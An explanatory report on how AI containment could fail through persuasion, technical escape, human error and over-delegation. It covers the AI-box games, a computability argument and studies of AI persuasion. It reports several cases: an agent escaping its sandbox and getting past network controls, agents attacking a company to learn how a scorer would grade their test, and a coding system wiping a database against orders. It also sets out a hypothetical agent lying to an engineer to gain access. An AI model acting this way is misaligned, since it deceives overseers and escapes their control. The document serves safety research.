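# How AI containment could fail: persuasion, technical escape, human error and over-delegation

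## What containment is, and how the argument for its failure runs

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI system's effects within limits set by its operators, using technical barriers, rules and human decisions. Older writing calls it confinement or boxing. It differs from alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the objectives its developers or operators intend, and it matters most where alignment has failed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developer is enough for control but not necessary, because safety measures can keep an unaligned system under control.

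Many arguments that humanity could lose control of AI assume that containment would fail. In the best-known scenario, a confined AI persuades someone to let it out, but containment can fail in other ways, and "out" can mean several different things.

### The boundaries around an AI system

The question of containment arises mostly for agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little supervision. At least five boundaries limit what an agent can do: the sandbox it works in, the developer's network, the protection around the model weights, the agent's permissions, and the people who can change any of these.

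A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes its sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions and restrict what code it can run. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) says a sandbox should limit which files an agent can see and which network addresses it can contact, and should give it no credentials (passwords and access keys) unless someone grants them. The paper adds that these limits protect nothing unless every relevant effect passes through the sandbox's checks. A single helper program running outside the sandbox, or a single unfiltered channel, leaves an opening. Useful agents tend to need such openings, for example to install software, so the safety of a real sandbox depends heavily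 on how well its operators guard them.

An agent that leaves the sandbox still faces the traffic controls on the developer's network. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 an agent that had taken over the virtual machine hosting its sandbox tried to reach the internet, ran into the company's outbound network controls, and got past them by exploiting a separate piece of internal software.

A trained model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy and the computers to run it can use the model. An agent can act across the internet while its weights stay on the developer's machines, where staff can shut it down. If the AI copies its own weights to computers the developer does not control (self-exfiltration), staff can no longer shut down that copy, and fixing the security flaw it used to get out will not bring it back.

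*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes security controls, which determine what an agent can reach even when it oversteps its authority, from permissions and credentials, which determine what it is allowed to do. An agent may be able to reach a live database but have orders not to alter it, in which case only the order protects the database. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) cite a coding system that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

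People are also a boundary. Engineers edit network rules, administrators issue credentials, and managers decide when an agent no longer needs a reviewer. Any of them may act as a gatekeeper, a person whose decision can let an AI past a barrier. This boundary is unusual because the right person can open any of the other four without anyone attacking it.

A breach is any crossing of a containment boundary, regardless of who or what caused it, what the AI intended, or how much has gone wrong. Breaching one boundary does not by itself breach the others. For example, a sandbox breach does not move the model's weights, and stealing a copy of the weights does not give the thief access to the developer's payment systems.

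### Loss of control and its degrees

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

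What counts as evidence depends on the definition. On the most literal reading of the European text, the wiped database would count, since the user could not direct the system. Under the Safety Report's definition it would not, because the system was easy to stop. Stix and colleagues think the European drafters did not intend the literal reading. It would also be an odd use of the term, because a single disobedient act that someone can halt at once is a malfunction that leaves people in charge.

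The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguished active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, the AI's own behaviour defeats or evades human oversight. Someone may have built or instructed it to do so, but most research has concerned cases that nobody intended. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems without meaningful oversight, either because the systems are too opaque, complex or fast or because people no longer have an incentive to oversee them. This can happen without any barrier breaking or the AI resisting anyone. The 2026 edition's chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, as do Uuk and colleagues, so there is less published evidence on passive loss of control than its place in the definition would suggest.

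Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They derived the three degrees by placing these 12 scenarios on two scales: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

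- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its upper limit is a loss of about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from the US government's threshold for a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

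Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control, partly because none of the concrete scenarios in the literature was that mild. Their scheme helps prevent loose use of the term, but a limitation for judging containment is that it uses the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. A violent event that ends in a day can therefore look the same on the plot as a quiet one that nobody can end. An AI that had copied its weights to unknown computers and so far done nothing else would have cost almost nothing, yet it might already be impossible to bring back under control. The review also left out gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain, so much of passive loss of control has no place on the scale.

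### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument from a misaligned AI to active loss of control runs as follows.

1. A capable AI system is misaligned.
2. It gains, by the measure of its own objectives, from being unconfined.
3. It can get past its barriers.
4. People cannot restore control afterwards.

All four premises have to be true of the same system, and the system has to act on what it stands to gain. Bengio and colleagues instead divide the requirements into capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. Propensity corresponds roughly to premises 1 and 2, while capability and environment together determine whether premises 3 and 4 hold. Whether an AI can get past its barriers therefore depends on both the AI and the barriers people chose, so the same model may be safely confined at one company and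 barely confined at another.

Uuk and colleagues assessed the evidence for the AI's side of this argument, drawing on 19 empirical studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception, persuasion and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious limits, chiefly that results from artificial test settings may not carry over to real use. The rating does not mean that the risk is small. Their evidence also covers only models available by mid-2025, so it omits the newer systems in use at the end of 2026.

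A standard defence of premise 2 is instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent will usually do better at whatever it is pursuing if it has more resources and less interference. This can apply even to an AI with modest aims, because any task that is easier to finish, or to fake, from outside the barrier gives it a reason to cross. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the OpenAI agents which attacked an outside company in July 2026 seemed mainly to be after information on how an automated scorer would mark their test.

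Premise 3 is the question of containment itself, and the main subject from here on. Premise 4 is the one people most often skip, since it is easy to treat an AI's escape as the end of the story. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) finds that the literature deals almost exclusively with alignment and prevention, and hardly at all with what to do once a system is operating outside human control. (The paper uses "containment" more narrowly than this report does, to mean the emergency measures that would halt such a system.) It also distinguishes recovery that is extremely costly from recovery that is impossible. This matters for premise 4, which is false as stated if recovery is merely costly, however large the damage.

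METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the one direct assessment of how premises 3 and 4 stood early in 2026. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined whether agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment, meaning an AI running without its developer's authorisation or oversight, inside or outside the developer's systems. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the plausible robustness to rise substantially within months, so its conclusion about robustness is probably more out of date than its conclusion about small deployments.

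### Four routes past the barriers

Premise 3 says nothing about how the barriers give way. Four routes could make it true, and they put the failure in different places.

| Route | Who or what fails | Must the AI want to get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | A gatekeeper, whose decision the AI changes by argument, pressure or deceit | Yes, or it must want something the gatekeeper controls |
| Technical escape | A technical barrier, which the AI itself defeats | Yes, at least as a means to finishing its task |
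| Human error | Someone who builds, configures or watches a barrier and makes a mistake | No |
| Over-delegation | People who hand over more authority, access or trust than they can effectively supervise | No |

"Want" here means to behave in a way that works towards an outcome. The argument doesn't depend on whether the system has experiences or desires of its own.

A hypothetical case illustrates all the routes to failure. A freight company rents an AI model from a developer and uses it as a coding agent to maintain its billing software. The agent works in a sandbox, and its only network access is to an internal server from which it can download software packages. An engineer approves each change before it goes live. The agent then has to fix a failing test that depends on a file on an outside website.

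The agent might write to the engineer on duty that invoices will stop overnight unless someone allows access to the site. The claim is false, but the engineer is busy and adds the site to the approved list. The network barrier worked as designed throughout, but the agent used deception to persuade the engineer, who had the authority to open it and misjudged the request.

Or, without involving the engineer, the agent might find a flaw in the package server that makes the server fetch any web address on request, and use that flaw to get the file. This is a small technical escape in which no person has made a decision. The agent is trying to make a test pass and has no interest in freedom.

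Suppose instead that one administrator loosened the rules for part of the network in March, for a different project, and another moved the agent's sandbox into that part in May. Each change was reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent get the file by requesting it in the ordinary way. OpenAI lists this pattern, in which several seemingly unrelated changes combine to create a gap, as a common source of accidental security holes. A perfectly aligned agent could cross the boundary here without any sign that it existed, and a misaligned agent could use the same gap without any special ability.

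In the over-delegation case, after eight months of good work from the agent, the company drops the approval step, grants full internet access, and gives the agent credentials to deploy its own changes. Nobody has made a slip or been deceived. There may be no breach either, because the company widened the limits and the agent stayed within them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists the mental habit behind such decisions as a general pattern of failure, in which a controller grows confident from past performance and stops scrutinising outputs. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If this continues until no one at the company understands the billing system well enough to take it back, the result is a local form of passive loss of control, which can happen even if premises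 1 and 2 are false.

The routes also make one another easier. An engineer who has approved four hundred legitimate requests is easier to deceive with the next one, and an agent with broad credentials has less need to exploit software flaws.

The agent does not gain access to its own weights in any of these four versions. The developer holds them and can immediately cut off the freight company's access to the model. The damage would count as a deviation on the scale used by Stix and colleagues. To cause a lasting loss of control, the agent would have to get from the billing system to somewhere it could keep running after both companies had noticed and tried to stop it.

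## Early arguments that no confinement could hold

The freight company's agent had a narrow task and could not reach its own weights, but early writing on confinement was mostly about superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes the best human minds in practically every field. No such system existed to test, so the writers argued from principle. Several concluded that a superintelligence would get past any barrier people could build. If they were right, premise 3 would hold for a superintelligence however the sandbox was designed.

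### From leaking programs to a captive mind

Confinement began as a problem about ordinary software. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how someone could let an untrusted program work on private data without the program passing that data to anyone else. Even with the obvious outputs closed, a program can signal through channels nobody intended, for example by slowing the machine down in a pattern that another program can time. Fox (2024) gives a simple example of a leak in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. A program writes a secret into its working memory, erases it, and then computes a harmless answer. Anyone watching the memory learns the secret, even though the output doesn't reveal it.

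Lampson's program leaks only if its author wrote it to. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered a captive that could plan. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could keep superhuman machines inside physical confinement or binding rules and safely examine and use their results. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner could surely, over some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

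The prisoner's speed advantage in this thought experiment is less useful than it looks. At a ratio of a million to one, the prisoner can spend ten years on a message while about five minutes pass for the masters, but a reply that takes them a minute to type takes almost two years to arrive. The prisoner therefore has plenty of time to prepare but hardly any chance to learn how these particular masters react, which is much of what a manipulator needs to know. Vinge doubted that speed was the important part. He called a fast human-like mind "weak superhumanity" and pointed out that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, might never reach a human insight. He thought strong superhumanity would be profoundly different and hard to describe. His argument is therefore most concrete about a weakly superhuman prisoner, and he offers no mechanism by which a strongly superhuman one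 would escape.

The philosopher David Chalmers, whose proposal Fox discusses, suggested in 2010 that developers start advanced AI systems in simulated worlds and study them there. He called the ideal version "leakproof" and argued that nobody could achieve it, because people have to observe the simulation to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe affects them. They can also give the AI more access, so an AI that understands them can try to influence that decision. To have any hope of containing it, they would need to stop information getting in as well as out, since an AI that had read human texts could model their psychology without speaking to them. Language models don't meet that condition, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing.

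Chalmers thought a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world would almost certainly succeed. He still considered such worlds useful, because they could hold earlier, less capable systems long enough for people to study them and decide whether to go further. On his account, then, the claim that no confinement could hold applies only to the most capable systems.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated confinement as one of several ways to control an AI. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises his scheme, which separates limiting what an AI can do from shaping its goals. People could limit an AI by boxing it, which means restricting its physical and informational contact with the world. They could also make it depend on rewards they control, run it on poor hardware or data, or set tripwires that shut it down if it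 becomes too dangerous. Bostrom found weaknesses in all of these methods. For instance, an AI working for a reward might not trust people to deliver it. He treated such limits as a supplement to giving the AI acceptable goals, a more moderate position than Vinge's.

The stronger claim still has supporters. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys experts' public statements and describes an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence. Their central forecast is that people will build such systems before working out how to control them. They also believe that nobody could keep or regain control of a superintelligence once its goals conflicted with human ones. Adherents of a rival "dominance doctrine" expect AI to advance about as fast, but assume that whoever builds a superintelligence will be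 able to control it.

### The usefulness dilemma

Several of these arguments rest on a dilemma. An AI that is not allowed to communicate is useless, but if people act on an AI's answers, it is already affecting the world. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the safe extreme with an AI inside a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, where it would provide no benefit to its owners. Fox, following Chalmers, similarly argues that an AI denied all facts about the real world cannot help with any real problem.

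The obvious compromise is an AI that only answers questions, called an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examines ways of controlling an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. Suppose a drug company asks an oracle for a new antibiotic and manufactures the molecule it describes. If the molecule does slow damage that no trial detects, the oracle has harmed thousands of people without breaching any technical barrier, because the company itself acted on the answer.

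Operators can make that channel narrower. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy suggested in 2012 that an AI might answer only yes or no. Each answer carries one bit, so the AI can only choose between two courses of action that its operators have already thought of, and it has little room to persuade them. The restriction weakens as questions accumulate, since twenty yes-or-no answers can pick one outcome out of about a million. Bostrom proposed building several slightly different oracles and showing people only the answers on which all of them agree. This would catch an oracle that lies alone, but not several with the same hidden aim that independently settle on the same lie. Operators could also ask only for answers that a simple program can check, such as the factors of a large number. A wrong answer would then fail the check however persuasive it sounded, but most of what people want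 from AI can't be checked this way.

The dilemma shows that an AI cannot be useful without having some effect on the world, but containment does not require eliminating every effect. Many arrangements between silence and unrestricted conversation give up some usefulness for some safety, and an AI that can communicate under such limits may still be contained.

Vinge thought people would not accept the loss. In his reply to Drexler, he argued that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a machine clearly inferior to unrestricted ones, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. His argument rests on incentives, so it applies even if the confined AI is not superhuman. It has probably held up better than any other early argument, since companies now routinely give AI agents internet access and credentials.

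### The AI-box experiments

Many people new to the argument reply that the keepers can just say no. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tested that reply with a game in 2002. He played a confined AI, a volunteer played its gatekeeper, and the two typed to each other in a private chat channel for at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered Nathan Russell $10 in March and David McFadzean $20 in July if they kept the AI confined, but both let the AI out.

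The players in these two games had agreed only on secrecy and a minimum time. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after the second game, although he says he had followed the rules for the AI player in both games.

- The AI player may lie and manipulate, and may promise or threaten anything inside the story, but may not offer the other player any real inducement.
- Only a voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release is not a win, and neither is getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to get loose.
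- The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason, or drop out of character, but must stay engaged until the time is up. Destroying the AI as soon as it argues for its freedom is not allowed.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without a committee or advice from friends.
- The AI player supplies the results of any test. A gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one by the AI player's say-so, and cannot then report that it killed the patients.
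- Neither player may ever reveal more than the outcome unless both agree.

Yudkowsky defended the secrecy by arguing that sceptics who read a winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. They cannot reassure themselves this way if they do not know what persuaded the gatekeeper.

He later played three more games, with stakes of up to $5,000, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. He won one, lost two and then stopped, bringing his total to three wins in five games. Retellings that mention only the first two games, both wins, make the method look more reliable than it was.

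Others have repeated the game with mixed results. Fox refers to a larger series by a player named Corwin, also in 2002, with similar outcomes. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, the pseudonymous Tuxedage reported two wins after an earlier loss, but one of the wins was as the gatekeeper, meaning the AI stayed in. Tuxedage also found the original rules unsatisfactory and wrote a modified set. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of letting the AI out.

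Supporters of the boxing argument infer from these games that if a human can persuade a gatekeeper in a couple of hours of typing, a superintelligence certainly could. The step from human to superintelligence is fairly safe, because an AI that is better than people at nearly everything would presumably be better at persuasion too. The weak part is the assumption that people guarding a real system would respond as the volunteers in the games did.

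Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Such people might be harder to persuade than average, but they were also interested enough to spend an evening arguing with him about the subject, and a bored security officer might be better at saying no. In the first two games, the gatekeepers risked $10 or $20 and some embarrassment, whereas a real gatekeeper might believe that many lives depended on refusing. Yudkowsky played three later games for larger stakes and lost two of them. This is consistent with people holding out better when more is at risk, but three games are too few to separate the effect of money from luck or the choice of opponents.

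The lack of transcripts weakens the evidence more. A gatekeeper might have opened the box because a reported release would make the public take AI risk seriously, a reason that could persuade a player in a game but would be irrelevant to someone guarding a real AI. The rules appear to forbid the AI player from using this argument, but outsiders cannot check whether the AI player complied. The sample is also tiny. Even if the five gatekeepers had been chosen at random, three releases would be compatible with a true release rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. Later reports do not help much in estimating the rate, because players who win have more reason to write about it. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

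A good reply to much of this is that Yudkowsky was disputing a universal claim, that no argument through a text terminal could ever make a determined person open the box, rather than estimating how often people would open it. One counterexample is enough to refute that claim. If someone who felt certain of holding out then gave in, the next person's certainty is weaker evidence that they will hold out. This reply works despite the small sample, and despite the secrecy as long as the release was genuine.

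But the games refute only the narrow claim "I could never be persuaded", which a sensible operator would not rely on for containment. The rules exclude most of the safeguards such an operator would use instead, such as requiring two people to agree, ending the conversation when it becomes strange, or having a colleague read the log. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try, and said he did not have time to test them. The rules also forbid the AI player from doing things a real AI could do, such as bribing or tricking the gatekeeper, or handing over a useful gift with a hidden purpose. The games are therefore a weak guide to how often a real gatekeeper would give in. Researchers have since obtained better evidence by measuring how well AI models persuade people.

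### The computability argument

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to prove mathematically that no confinement could hold, using the theory of what computers can and cannot calculate. They suppose that people want to run a program only if it will not harm anyone, and ask whether a second program could judge this correctly in every case.

1. Assume that someone has written such a checker, called Harm(R, D). Given any program R and any input D, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running R on D would harm people. A control program then runs R only when the checker reports no harm.
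2. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem. That is, no program can tell, for every program T and input I, whether T will eventually stop when run on I or will go on for ever.
3. Now write a program called HaltHarm(T, I). It first runs T on I in isolation, where T can hurt nobody, and afterwards runs a routine that does harm people. The harmful routine starts only if T stops, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
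4. Give HaltHarm to the checker. Its answer is "harmful" if and only if T stops on I. The checker has therefore solved the halting problem for whatever T and I anyone chooses, which Turing showed to be impossible. So the checker cannot exist.

The checker cannot avoid this by running T and waiting for it to stop. If T is still running after a century, it may stop the next day or never, and the checker must answer in finite time.

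Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any program, that the state of the world it takes as input could include any program and its data, and that it could take some harmful action. Judging what it will do would then require a checker that works for every program. They conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every instance of it. The Max Planck Society, which employed some of them, publicised the work under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which goes far beyond the theorem.

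The proof is sound for the problem as stated, so the dispute is about whether anyone containing an AI has to solve that problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER's researchers agreed that no procedure can predict the behaviour of every program, but wrote that engineers only need to predict the particular program they are working with, which is often possible. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

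Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would defeat the purpose of a superintelligence, which has to take in the state of the world and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. CSER replies that these problems, though hard, are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, yet nobody concludes that people are unpredictable in principle. Developers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and it might still surpass humans at everything they do.

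An example in the 2021 paper now supports CSER's side. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues noted that researchers did not yet know the answer even for machines with five internal states, because they had been unable to analyse some 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains undecidable, but people were able to solve this particular case after years of work. That does not show that anything comparable is feasible for an AI model with billions of weights, and CSER's researchers acknowledge that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

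Fox objects on different grounds. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computability, shows that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of how programs' outputs depend on their inputs. Fox points out that containment also depends on how a program produces those outputs. A program that writes a secret into memory and then erases it gives the same outputs as a harmless one, yet it leaks the secret. Rice's theorem does not cover such properties, so Fox considers it an open question whether containment is decidable. This is correct but not very reassuring, because Fox agrees that the problem is undecidable on the definition Alfonseca and colleagues use, and reaches a different answer by also requiring that nothing leak while the program runs. Fox even expects this stricter version to be undecidable, and cites Yudkowsky's games as a reason. The games do not support that conclusion, because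 the fact that some people give in to persuasion has no bearing on which problems an algorithm can solve.

A more useful objection is that the impossibility depends on a strict definition of success. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise", and the impossibility depends on that last condition. A cautious checker could spend one hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, approve the program if it finds one, and refuse it if not. This checker always finishes, and if its proofs are correct, it never approves a harmful program. It refuses HaltHarm unless it can prove that T runs for ever. It would also refuse many harmless programs, but the theorem does not rule that out. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that approximate methods could reduce the error rate to something "arbitrarily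 small, yet positive", but they do not mention that every remaining error could be a needless refusal.

Operators also do not have to predict everything a program will do, because a barrier can act when the program tries to do it. If the sandbox around HaltHarm blocks the harmful routine whenever it tries to reach the outside world, nobody needs to know whether T stops. Most real containment works this way. A firewall, for example, checks each connection as a program attempts it.

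Both methods bring back the dilemma about usefulness. Nobody can currently prove that a large AI model will do no harm in open-ended use, or even define harm precisely enough for such a proof, so a checker that approved only what it could verify would reject nearly every use people want. A barrier that acts at the last moment has to detect a harmful action as it happens, which is easy when the model tries to contact a forbidden network address but hard when it writes a paragraph of advice.

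## What experiments show about AI persuasion

Since the AI-box games, researchers have run controlled experiments on AI persuasion with tens of thousands of participants, mostly about political opinions. None of the participants was guarding an AI, but the experiments measure how far an AI's words can change what a person thinks or does, and escape through persuasion depends on that.

### How researchers measure persuasion

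In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with an AI instructed to argue for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chats with an AI about something neutral, because people's answers drift between the two ratings even if nobody has argued with them. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

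An effect of 10 percentage points means that average agreement ends up 10 points higher on the scale, not that a tenth of the participants changed sides. Everyone could have moved from 40 to 50, or a fifth of them could have moved from 25 to 75 while the rest stayed put. This matters for containment because a gatekeeper who moves from 5 to 15 still refuses. Some papers use standard deviations instead, a unit that depends on how widely people's answers vary. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports one result as 0.36 standard deviations, about half a point on a five-point scale, and 21 percentage points more support in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote.

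Better experiments also test human persuaders who argue for the same positions, and check weeks or months later whether the effects lasted. The human comparison is informative only if the humans are good at persuading and have a reason to try. Whether the effect lasts matters less for a gatekeeper than for a voter, because a gatekeeper can open a barrier in a moment, and changing their mind the next day may not undo the damage.

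### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, AI models and people argued for the same ten UK policy positions in text chats, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The elite debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and the best performer in each group except the ordinary survey workers won £1,000.

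| Human persuaders | Experience | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 career conversations | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected survey workers | Top performers among 1,154 in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | At least a semi-final in a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |

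The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points on average. To check whether a few exceptional humans were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments, and found nobody who clearly beat the AI. Of the participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

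Coaching did not help the debaters much. Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of practice with a tool that let them debate the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their messages became longer and contained about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An unrestricted model sent almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Operators could put the same limits on the channel between an AI and its gatekeeper. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, but it would no longer be more persuasive than every human the researchers tested.

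These results apply to text conversations between strangers. Experienced negotiators might be more persuasive than debaters, and anyone might be more persuasive face to face. The participants also had no duty to resist persuasion and lost nothing by changing their minds.

### From opinions to actions

To let an AI out of containment, a gatekeeper has to act, not just agree with it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

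In a separate project, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used real petitions, which people signed with their name and email address on another website. After conversations with an AI averaging seven minutes, the share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are large effects for such short conversations, although signing a petition takes little effort.

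The conditions in which the AI changed attitudes most were not the ones in which it gained the most signatures. One experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight, too few to rule out a moderate correlation between the two outcomes. Better evidence that they differ is that telling the AI to concentrate on facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting signatures. Opinion experiments may therefore be a poor guide to which model or method would get a gatekeeper to act.

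Attitudes also changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same holds for gatekeepers, the determined sceptic of the AI-box games is less at risk than someone like the freight company's engineer, who would quite like the test to pass and needs only a reason to approve the request today.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

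The participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which someone would argue with them. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a chatbot that 3,160 US voters used for four weeks before the experiment and eight weeks during it. For one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks. A single open argument with another group at the end of the study produced the 0.36 effect mentioned earlier.

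Part of the explanation is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and never with 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade. But users whose habits gave it more chances received over twice as many arguments, and their views changed no more than other users' did. Even among users who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The arguments were also short, typically about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

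This is only partly reassuring about gatekeepers. Someone who reviews an agent's requests has to read them, so the agent always has a chance to persuade them. But an agent doing this covertly would still have to hold back to avoid being noticed. Users rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, even though it was instructed to be subtle, and an AI that argued harder would have been easier to catch. The experiment did not test a model trained for covert persuasion, which might do better.

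### How long the effect lasts

Most of the change in political opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months after the original chat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

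An earlier and better-known experiment suggested more lasting change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo discussed a conspiracy theory with people who believed in it, using evidence tailored to what each person had said. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers had found inconsistencies in their dataset but said the findings held up on reanalysis. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall of about 20%. Factual beliefs may be easier to change permanently than views on policy, because a person who has learned that a piece of evidence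 was false has a reason not to return to the old belief.

### Why AI models persuade

Proposed explanations for AI's persuasiveness include that it may supply more facts, tailor its arguments to the listener, benefit from training in persuasion, grow more persuasive as models get larger, or have unlimited time and patience. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested most of these explanations in experiments with 76,977 UK participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models are now old, but the comparisons between methods are still the most thorough available.

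The number of factual claims is the best-supported explanation for AI's persuasiveness. Models told to give facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than giving facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The comparison with experts also supports this explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12, and once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

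This does not show how the claims persuade people. Slowing the AI changed its speed and the length of its messages as well as the number of claims. People may have been impressed by the number of arguments without weighing each one, or making more arguments may have made the AI more likely to hit on the one that mattered to a particular person.

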